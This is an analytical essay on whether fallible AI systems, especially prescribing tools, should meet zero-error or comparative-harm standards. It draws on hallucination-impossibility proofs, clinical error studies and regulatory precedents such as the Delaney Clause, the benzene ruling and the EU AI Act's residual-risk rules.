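# Zero-Error Standards and Comparative Risk in Decisions to Deploy Fallible AI

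## The argument that unavoidable errors justify a ban

AI systems make mistakes that can injure people in medicine, on the road and in many other settings. Regulators, hospitals and companies therefore have to decide when to use a fallible system. Under a zero-error standard, they can use a system only if it makes no harmful errors of a given kind. Under a comparative standard, they can use it if doing so leads to less harm than the available alternatives, which usually means less harm than the people who do the job now cause. A fleet of driverless cars that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do would pass a comparative standard but fail a zero-error one.

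Carlos Gershenson, a systems scientist at Binghamton University, argued for caution in *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (The Conversation, 2025). He was partly concerned about a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, cleared or authorized it. (AGORA, an archive of AI laws and bills, lists it as proposed and not enacted.) Both conditions apply to the product as a whole, and neither requires a doctor to review individual prescriptions.

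Gershenson holds that AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate. One reason is that categories overlap. Two patients with identical records can have different illnesses, and no program that sees only the records can get both right. *The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, 2025), which Gershenson co-wrote, argues that such overlap limits accuracy in a way that more data and bigger models cannot overcome. On this basis, he appeals to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a threat of serious harm can justify protective measures before anyone has proved the harm. He concludes that AI should not prescribe without human oversight, but he does not ask doctors to give up AI.

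Other people go further, though few call for a complete ban. The blogger who reposted the article at Naked Capitalism introduced it by saying she was "very much opposed to using AI in medicine, as in my care", which is a patient's preference more than a policy. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has called for an "immediate pause" on bringing AI into health care. But Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that even this union leaves open the possibility that AI could help its members. According to Futurism's *Double Agent*, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, said of AI agents that "there is no way they can be reliable" and agreed with his interviewer that people should forget about having them run nuclear power plants.

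The most demanding version of this argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in the magazine Nautilus that people can never be sure of explaining, predicting or verifying what such a system will do. With stakes this high, they wrote, it is "not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence", and they called for a pause in development. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* recounts how Jan Leike, then in charge of AI safety at OpenAI, answered a similar demand for near-perfect solutions. He said that the real world offers no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough".

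### The argument in standard form

Stripped of its particular subject, the case for a ban has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system will make errors.
2. Some of those errors will do serious harm.
3. No one should deploy a system that will do serious harm.
4. So the authorities should ban the system.

Few writers accept all four lines of the argument. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli come close in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), a mathematical paper on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's answer and the correct one. They prove that models trained only on examples of questions and answers will hallucinate on some questions, and they present it as a "direct corollary" that such models, without outside aids such as human control, "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making".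 But the theorem supports only premise 1, because it shows only that errors will exist. The corollary also depends on their judgment that errors in decisions about human life are "very likely to be unacceptable", which is a moral claim close to premise 3.

Each step of the argument needs its own test. Premise 1 depends on what impossibility results establish about systems in practical use. The title of one reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), illustrates how errors might be inevitable and still very rare. Testing premise 2 requires measuring how often errors hurt someone, how badly, and how that compares with the harm caused by human drivers or doctors. Premise 3 raises most of the moral questions. It depends on whether any risk above zero can be tolerable, what the precautionary principle requires, whether the harm of going without the system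 counts, and whether some harms are so grave or so different in kind that a favourable comparison cannot excuse them. The step from 3 to 4 assumes that the only alternative to a ban is unrestricted deployment.

Gershenson's own conclusion does not fit this argument. A doctor who checks an AI's prescriptions will sooner or later approve a bad one, so a supervised system will also do serious harm, and premise 3 rules it out too. Anyone who accepts supervision as enough has already accepted some serious harm, presumably on the comparative grounds that supervised use does enough good or that the alternatives are no safer.

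### Errors, harm and the baseline

An error is a departure from the correct or appropriate output, and a harm is an injury or loss to somebody. Most errors never become harms, because an error generally has to get past everyone who might have stopped it. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists*, a study from South Korea, covers 9,046 medication errors from 2013 to mid-2021. Pharmacists or patients caught 88.3% of them before anyone took the medicine, and 1.6% caused moderate to severe harm. Prescribing accounted for 89.5% of all the errors but only 10% of the harmful ones, while dispensing accounted for 6.7% of the errors and 73.3% of the harmful ones. Some of this difference reflects who was reporting, since pharmacists can catch a doctor's mistakes more easily than their own.

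AI errors vary in the same way. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 hospital visits by two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models invented some details and left out important ones, but the average error had a low potential for harm. Conversely, high accuracy does not guarantee safety. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) calls accuracy on standard tests a poor proxy for clinical safety, and cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe.

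What matters for the decision is the error rate together with the severity of each error. If p is the probability of a given error in one use of the system and s is its severity, the expected harm per use is the sum over all possible errors:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Suppose two prescribing systems each handle 10,000 prescriptions. One makes 200 errors of severity 1, such as a day of nausea. The other makes 2 errors of severity 1,000. The second system has a hundredth of the error rate but ten times the expected harm (2,000 against 200). A comparative standard, in its simplest form, requires the system's expected harm, H, to be lower than that of its alternatives. A zero-error standard requires the probability, p, of every harmful error of the kind in question to be exactly zero, so it rejects a chance of one in ten billion as well as one in ten.

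The formula requires values for p, which are not always available. In the technical sense, a decision is made under risk when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, and under uncertainty when they are unknown or known only roughly. Refilling a common blood-pressure drug is close to a decision under risk, because doctors have done it millions of times and have records of what goes wrong. Hunt and Yampolskiy are writing about decisions under uncertainty, where no such record exists.

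The comparison also needs a baseline, the performer or state of affairs against which to judge the system. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 100 cases based on real consultations in which a general physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated the possible actions in each case by benefit and harm, and an action or omission counted as severely harmful only if three physicians all rated it so. Following a model's advice exactly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, so every model fails a zero-error standard. But doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any model's advice. Over 80% of the models' severe errors were themselves omissions, where the advice left out something it should have included.

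These figures describe potential harm, assuming a doctor treats the advice as complete, and the automatic grader was strict about anything a model implied but did not state. Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because a patient without AI normally gets a doctor's own plan. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 general physicians wrote better plans with AI help than with conventional resources, but still scored below the leading models working alone. Advice that looks dangerous compared with a perfect answer can therefore look rather good compared with an unaided generalist's plan.

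### Two ways of being wrong

Once there is a baseline, a decision can go wrong in two directions.

| | The system does less harm than its alternatives | The system does more harm than its alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Correct approval | Mistaken approval |
| Refuse | Mistaken refusal | Correct refusal |

The argument for a ban is based only on the top right-hand cell. If premises 1 and 2 hold for every AI system, a zero-error standard rules out every AI system. This prevents all mistaken approvals, but it also means mistakenly refusing any system that would have done less harm than whatever people use instead.

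Decision-makers rarely know for certain whether a system is worse than its alternatives, so it is reasonable to lean towards one mistake or the other. Let q be the probability that the system is worse, A the loss from a mistaken approval and R the loss from a mistaken refusal. Approval has the lower expected loss when qA is less than (1 − q)R, or equivalently when q is below R/(A + R). If a mistaken approval would be nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the system should be approved only if the chance that it is worse is under 10%. If a mistaken approval would be a million times as bad, approval would require much stronger evidence, because that chance would have to be below about one in a million.

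A zero-error standard is different in kind from giving mistaken approvals extra weight, however large. Someone who weighs a mistaken approval a million times as heavily as a mistaken refusal would still approve a system that is certain to do less harm than its alternatives, while someone applying a zero-error standard would reject that system because it still does some harm.

### What a yes-or-no question hides

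The table has two rows because it simplifies. In practice there are at least five things to do with a fallible system:

- refuse it;
- restrict it to some uses, for example with what *Hallucination is Inevitable* calls "fences", a list of critical tasks that no one should ever fully automate;
- require supervision, as the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization do when they recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use, according to BMJ Future Health (2026);
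- release it in stages, each one conditional on good enough evidence from the stage before;
- release it fully.

In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic renews prescriptions under a scheme that lets the state waive laws for promising AI companies. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a programme for refills only, with human doctors reviewing every order in the initial phase. As of July 2026, the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors.

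The way people ask the question tends to leave out such positions. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) asked his LinkedIn followers when the FDA might allow AI to prescribe without human intervention. Of 348 respondents, 36% answered never and 34% expected it within two to five years. An informal poll of his followers is weak evidence about public opinion, and neither answer specifies which drugs AI would prescribe or what trials would come first. Mesko himself favors a graduated approach, with as much autonomy as the evidence and safeguards justify.

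### Doctors and drivers under the same rule

Premise 3 is written about AI systems, but its reasoning applies equally to people. Human clinicians make errors, some of them fatal. *Preventable medication harm across health care settings*, a systematic review, cites estimates of 237 million medication errors a year in England, with preventable drug reactions causing 712 deaths and contributing to 1,708 more. That is around one death for every 98,000 errors, so the great majority are survivable, but the number of deaths is still far from zero. Human drivers also kill people every year. If the certainty of some serious harm were enough to justify a ban, people would have to be banned from prescribing drugs and from driving.

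Ten million prescriptions are practically sure to harm someone, whether an AI system or doctors write them, and societies license doctors knowing this. A defender of a ban might object that comparing an AI system with doctors confuses individuals with populations, since many doctors retire without having killed a patient. But that difference arises because a single doctor writes far fewer prescriptions than the AI system, so the fair comparison is between equal numbers of prescriptions.

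The defender can repair premise 3 in two natural ways. One is to limit it to harms too large for anyone to undo. This suits Hunt and Yampolskiy, whose subject is the loss of human control over AI, but it doesn't support banning AI from refilling prescriptions. The other is to name something that makes AI errors worse than human errors of the same number and severity, such as a single flaw repeated across every copy of a program, or the lack of anyone to hold responsible. That may be right, but the defender has to argue for it, because the fact that AI makes mistakes doesn't show that its mistakes are worse.

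## What it means that errors cannot be eliminated

Premise 1, that the system will make errors, is true of any AI system that answers a wide range of questions, for two separate reasons. First, patients with different illnesses can have identical medical records, which can cause many errors by doctors as well as machines. Second, no computer program can answer every possible question correctly. This second limit may hardly matter in practice, although it sounds more drastic.

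### Overlap in the data

Suppose a symptom comes from illness A in 70% of cases and from illness B in the other 30%, and nothing else tells them apart. The best possible diagnostician, human or machine, answers A every time and is wrong for 30% of patients. Answering A for a random 70% of patients and B for the rest would raise the error rate to 42% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7).

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. It depends on the information available, so a blood test that separated A from B perfectly would reduce it to zero. A doctor who examines the patient may notice something that isn't in the records, and would then face a lower minimum than a program that sees only the records. Gershenson has this kind of overlap in mind. It is a good reason to collect better information, but it doesn't show that a machine will do worse than a doctor who has the same information.

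The policy with the lowest error rate is not always the safest. Suppose 70% of patients have illness A, 30% have illness B, and missing B does ten times as much harm as missing A. Always answering B is wrong more than twice as often as always answering A, but its expected harm per patient is 0.7 (0.7 × 1) rather than 3 (0.3 × 10).

### The diagonal argument

The theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* concerns computability, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. Its proof adapts a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It goes as follows:

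1. List all the language models of a given kind, such as those that run within a certain time limit. Count each stage of a model's training as a separate entry.
2. List every possible question.
3. Draw up a table of every model's answer to every question.
4. Define the correct answer to Question 0 as something other than Model 0's answer, the correct answer to Question 1 as something other than Model 1's answer, and so on down the diagonal.
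5. Every model in the list is now wrong about at least one question.

Here is a small corner of such a table, where each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **5** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 0 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A small change to step 4 produces infinitely many errors. For each Question n, we choose a correct answer that differs from the answers of Models 0 through n. Model 0 is then wrong about every question, Model 1 about every question from Question 1 onwards, and so on. The same reasoning works for any single model, whatever its design or training data.

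Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's corollary about safety-critical decisions excludes models with external aids, such as databases, programmed safety rules and human control. They say the theorem does not apply to a model that can consult an outside source of knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth from something other than its training examples. They note that popular chatbots already use search engines and calculators. The corollary therefore applies only to a model working without any such aids, which is not how most people propose to use AI in hospitals.

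Even for a model working alone, the proof has little bearing on ordinary questions, because step 4 chooses the "correct" answers so that the models get them wrong. A pocket calculator is also a program, so there is some set of "correct answers" on which it fails infinitely often, yet it still adds correctly. The paper does identify some real problems that are too hard for any fast program, such as listing every string of n letters made up of a's and b's. For n = 50 there are over a quadrillion strings, which no doctor could list either. The paper also acknowledges that its theorem does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, which presumably include most of the errors that matter in medicine.

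### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and three colleagues accept the diagonal argument and prove a slightly stronger version of it. They also prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes.

Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose people send whole numbers to a program, and half of them are 1, a quarter are 2, an eighth are 3 and so on. If the program fails on every number above 20, it fails on infinitely many inputs. But the chance that a given input is above 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

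Expected harm depends only on how likely and how severe each error is, not on how many different errors are possible. A program with only one wrong answer may be much more dangerous than one with infinitely many, if the one wrong answer is the dose of a common drug. If that drug comes up in one use out of 100, ten million uses will produce 100,000 errors. The program that fails on every number above 20 would make about ten errors in the same number of uses.

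The proof relies on a deliberately simple program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers from its training data and returns the stored answer when a question is repeated. With enough data, its stored questions include nearly every question anyone is likely to ask.

This guarantee holds only if the answers in the training data are all acceptable and the questions follow the same pattern as those that people will ask later. It also requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and no one could collect an answer to each. Suzuki and colleagues prove that even a cleverer program would need exponentially growing amounts of data unless it exploited the patterns of natural language. Real models exploit those patterns and need far less data,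 but the guarantee doesn't cover them. So the reply shows that the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect frequent errors, but it doesn't show that any actual system's errors are rare.

It also does not eliminate overlap. The proof assumes that every question has at least one acceptable answer. If a patient's records fit both illnesses, the only answer that is always acceptable is something like "probably A, possibly B", which is true but leaves the doctor to decide what to treat.

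In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) agrees that more data can make errors rare when the conditions of use match the training data, but he argues that intelligent systems have to work in a world where the future may not resemble the past. The appearance of a new virus would be one example. Adding a second model to catch the first one's errors would not remove the problem, because the second model would also meet cases unlike any it had seen. Xu points out that people generalize wrongly from limited experience too, so on his view errors are unavoidable for doctors as well.

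### Saying "I don't know"

A program can avoid giving false answers by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a program that has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining (learning to predict text from a huge collection of it).

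Their explanation of why base models hallucinate starts from the fact that anyone can use such a model to judge whether a statement is valid, by checking whether the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, roughly,

rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging validity

with some corrections that are usually small for base models. Judging validity is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, and hard for arbitrary facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares such facts to the birthdays of pets, which no program could work out from photographs. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because capitals appear many times.

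Later training could teach models to decline to answer when they are unsure, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. O4-mini looks slightly better if only correct answers are counted, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

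The researchers propose telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

Abstaining has a price, however. Suppose doctors ask a system 100 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 70% chance on the other 40. The expected results are:

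| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 87.4 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Answer only the 60 surer questions | 59.4 | 0.6 | 40 |

Holding back prevents 12 wrong answers and gives up 28 right ones. If unanswered questions do no good or harm, this is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (28/12). The case for holding back is stronger if a specialist can take the 40 questions and weaker if 40 patients go without advice. A system that had to avoid all errors would also need to decline the other 60 questions, because even a 99% chance of being right leaves some chance of error. Similarly, Bowen Xu objects to abstention as a general solution on the grounds that nobody wants an intelligent machine that answers only what it has memorized.

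Models can make fewer errors by abstaining when unsure, but they also give fewer right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their scores imply that Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 71% right and 28% wrong to 61% right and 9% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 49% right and 44% wrong to 42% right and 14% wrong. For both models, the check removed many more wrong answers than right ones. Without it, all four models in the study were so overconfident that, with a penalty of 3 or 9 points per mistake, they would have scored higher by declining every question.

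### Rates and severity

A system whose errors cannot be eliminated might be wrong in every second answer or in one in a billion, and its errors might kill people or merely waste their time. Deciding whether to deploy it requires measuring how often it errs and how severe the errors are.

Measured hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 when *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. But models that often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Other models tend to guess instead. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compared that family with three frontier models and found that two of the three guessed on most of the questions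 they could not answer correctly.

A rate also depends on what the researchers count. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented software packages when asked for programming help. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The best model did no better than the best one in a 2024 study. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per response, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

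Counting only serious errors can greatly change an error rate. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models without web search 100 orthodontic questions. They found a hallucination in 89.8% of the 500 responses, but only 13% of responses contained one that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest involved things like references that the researchers could not verify. The models' overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of clinically important hallucinations ranged only from 10% to 16%. Allaf and Ozcan decided for themselves which errors counted as important, and 45 of the questions contained invented details meant to mislead the models, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use.

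A model that makes fewer errors can also have a higher proportion of harmful ones. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 made 17 errors in 50 conversations, and 11 of those errors (65%) were harmful. Mistral Large made 114 errors, of which 37 (32%) were harmful. The o3 model was still safer, but comparing total errors would make its advantage look about twice as large as it was, because it made 6.7 times fewer errors overall but only 3.4 times fewer harmful ones.

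The most useful figures come from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers a tool that clinicians used in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient encounters and found hallucinations in 50 and harmful recommendations in 115, so at least 65 of the encounters with harmful advice involved no hallucination. Clinicians carried 67 of the harmful recommendations into their final notes. But the reviewers also found 118 encounters in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was completely gone by the final version. The reviewers judged records and did not measure patient outcomes, so the study can't establish whether the tool did more good than harm.

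## Zero-risk rules and tolerable-risk rules

Even when we know how often and how badly a system errs, we still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Premise 3 of the argument for a ban, that no one should deploy a system that will do serious harm, sets the acceptable amount at zero. Lawmakers have tried a limit of zero for other hazards, and they have also written rules that tolerate some risk.

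### Three meanings of "zero"

Zero harm can be a target to work toward while a technology is in use. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or suffers serious injury in road traffic. Sweden kept cars on the road while it put barriers between opposing lanes, replaced junctions with roundabouts and lowered speed limits. Annual road deaths fell from about 540 in 1997 to a little over 200 in the early 2020s. Replacing human drivers with driverless cars that killed half as many people would bring Sweden closer to its target.

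A rule can also use zero as a condition of entry, barring a product from the market if it poses any risk of a given kind. A zero-error standard for AI is a rule of this type. Someone can accept zero as a target but reject it as a condition of entry, just as a hospital can aim for no medication errors and keep its pharmacy open while some still occur.

Finally, a law can forbid one kind of act whatever the error rate. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Making such a system more accurate would not make it legal, because the images themselves are the harm. Other prohibitions of this kind are based on human dignity rather than the risk of error.

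### The Delaney Clause

The best-known condition of entry is an American rule about food additives. In the 1950s the FDA allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney complained that this had opened the door to carcinogens, and said the door "should be slammed shut and locked". In 1958 Congress put his wording into the food law, so that no additive could count as safe if it was "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The clause doesn't mention dose or probability. According to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals ruling from the Ninth Circuit, scientists had told Congress they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen, and recommended prohibiting them all. Congress passed a similar clause for color additives in 1960.

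Scientists later learned to estimate very small risks. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. Eating one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted amount of a natural mold toxin, carries a lifetime risk of about one in a million. Red No. 19 was therefore about as dangerous as eating one such peanut every six years, and Orange No. 17 as eating one every 13,000 years. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted that such risks were trivial but ruled, "with some reluctance", that the Delaney Clause had no exception for them.

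*Les v. Reilly* extended this reasoning to pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed residues of four cancer-causing pesticides in processed foods because it considered the risk negligible. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, this generally meant an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less. The court set aside the EPA's decision and said only Congress could change the rule.

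The Delaney clause applied to a pesticide that became more concentrated when a food was processed, but not if the concentration stayed within the limit for the raw food. The law could therefore ban one pesticide and permit another that was more likely to cause cancer. The EPA had pointed to this anomaly, known as the Delaney paradox. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm for both raw and processed foods.

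The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye found in candy and some medicines. High doses cause thyroid tumors in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, but studies found no such effect in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The FDA's highest estimate of human intake was less than a hundredth of a dose that had no relevant effect on the rats. In its Federal Register order (2025), the agency concluded that the dye met the general standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm", but that it had to revoke the approval "as a matter of law".

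The clause left the FDA some discretion. *FD&C Red No. 3*, an FDA page for consumers, explains that the agency refused to approve the dye for cosmetics in 1990 and announced in 1992 that it would also remove the dye from food. It then delayed the removal because of the resources required. For more than 30 years, the United States allowed the dye in food while banning it in cosmetics on the grounds that it caused cancer. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using it, and drug manufacturers until January 2028.

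The clause takes effect only when someone finds that an additive causes cancer, so more testing tends to produce more bans. One industry group counted four known human carcinogens in 1958 and 37 in 1978, along with over 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The results of a zero-error standard for AI would also depend on the amount of testing. A system that makes a harmful error once in every 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of making none in a 100-case test, but only about one chance in 22,000 of making none in a 10,000-case test. If regulators approved any system that made no errors in testing, they would be tolerating some error rate without saying so, and developers would have a reason to keep their tests small.

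### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a different kind of safety law in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set limits as low as industry could feasibly achieve. It therefore cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

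The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, in an opinion whose main parts three of the other eight justices joined, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". He pointed out that few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors was. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions even at the risk of overprotecting workers.

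The estimated risk from benzene fell between these examples. Industry witnesses estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. For each worker, that is at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of death over a 45-year career. The opinion does not settle whether a risk of this size would be significant, because OSHA had never made a finding on the question.

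The decision is consistent with the Delaney Clause. Stevens wrote that OSHA's reading of the law would have been proper if Congress had wanted to eliminate every risk of serious harm at work. A legislature can choose a zero-risk rule, but a duty to make something safe does not imply one. Someone who defends premise 3 because AI has to be safe therefore also has to argue that safety means no risk at all.

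### Limits above zero

Regulators who tolerate some risk have to say how much. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, uses three bands based on a person's chance of being killed in a given year:

| Annual risk of death | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Normally unacceptable, whatever the benefits |
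| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The legal meaning of "as low as reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 case about a coal mine. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is therefore still compulsory, though the regulator has not set a ratio at which the duty ends. The industry's estimate for benzene, 1 in 90,000 a year, falls in the middle band. A British regulator would allow benzene at that level but ask what it would cost to reduce exposure further.

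The British test can be stricter than a comparison with human performance. Suppose an AI system that prescribes drugs causes fewer deaths than doctors do, but its developer has left out an inexpensive check for dangerous drug interactions. The system would pass the comparison with doctors, as well as a rule that new systems be no worse than existing ones, but it would fail the British test until the developer added the check.

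Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of each way an aircraft can fail. A failure that would be catastrophic, such as the loss of flight controls, must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once every million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or about one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance of one in ten million equally among them.

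Engineers calculate such a low rate from the design because they cannot confirm it through flight testing. Being 95% confident of meeting the limit would require about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. This calculation would not work for two copies of the same AI model, because they would tend to fail on the same inputs.

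### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows some risk from the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Article 9 requires that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safety measures, be "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't set a numerical limit.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". This rule accepts any risk that no one can remove, so it is not a zero-risk rule. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called it unworkable because developers can always add one more safeguard and the rule doesn't specify when they can stop.

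Fraser and Bello y Villarino drew their evidence from medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible without considering costs. The bodies that certify devices reported confusion about when a product was safe enough to sell, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, like the one courts use in negligence cases, which weighs the likelihood and severity of a harm against the cost of preventing it and any loss of usefulness. They argued that this test would earn more trust because developers would have to justify not reducing a risk further, and that regulators and the people affected should also have a say in what is acceptable.

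The final Act moved partway towards their position. It requires developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. But "technically feasible" still does not directly address cost, and developers still have to decide for themselves what "acceptable" means.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compared AI rules in the EU, China and the United States and found that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure and specify the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then use statistical methods to estimate an upper bound on each system's failure rate, without needing access to its inner workings.

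A public limit could at least be debated, unlike a developer's private judgment. However, the tests that Levy and Perl recommend estimate only how often a system's correct classifications become wrong after small random changes to the inputs, which is a narrower measure than harm. A system could do well on these tests while misclassifying many of the original inputs. The tests also exclude deliberate attacks. A single limit on the probability of failure does not account for severity, though the authority could set stricter limits for worse failures, as aviation regulators do.

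The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one purpose of the delay was to make sure companies would have technical standards to follow. Those standards may define "acceptable" more precisely.

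### The attraction of eliminating a risk

People seem to value reducing a risk to zero more than an equal or larger reduction that leaves some risk behind. Psychologists call this zero-risk bias. In a 1993 study, Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two hazardous waste sites. The first site caused eight cases of cancer a year and the second caused four. Two plans would each prevent six cases. The third would prevent only five, but these included all four at the second site. Of the respondents, 42% ranked the third plan above at least one of the others.

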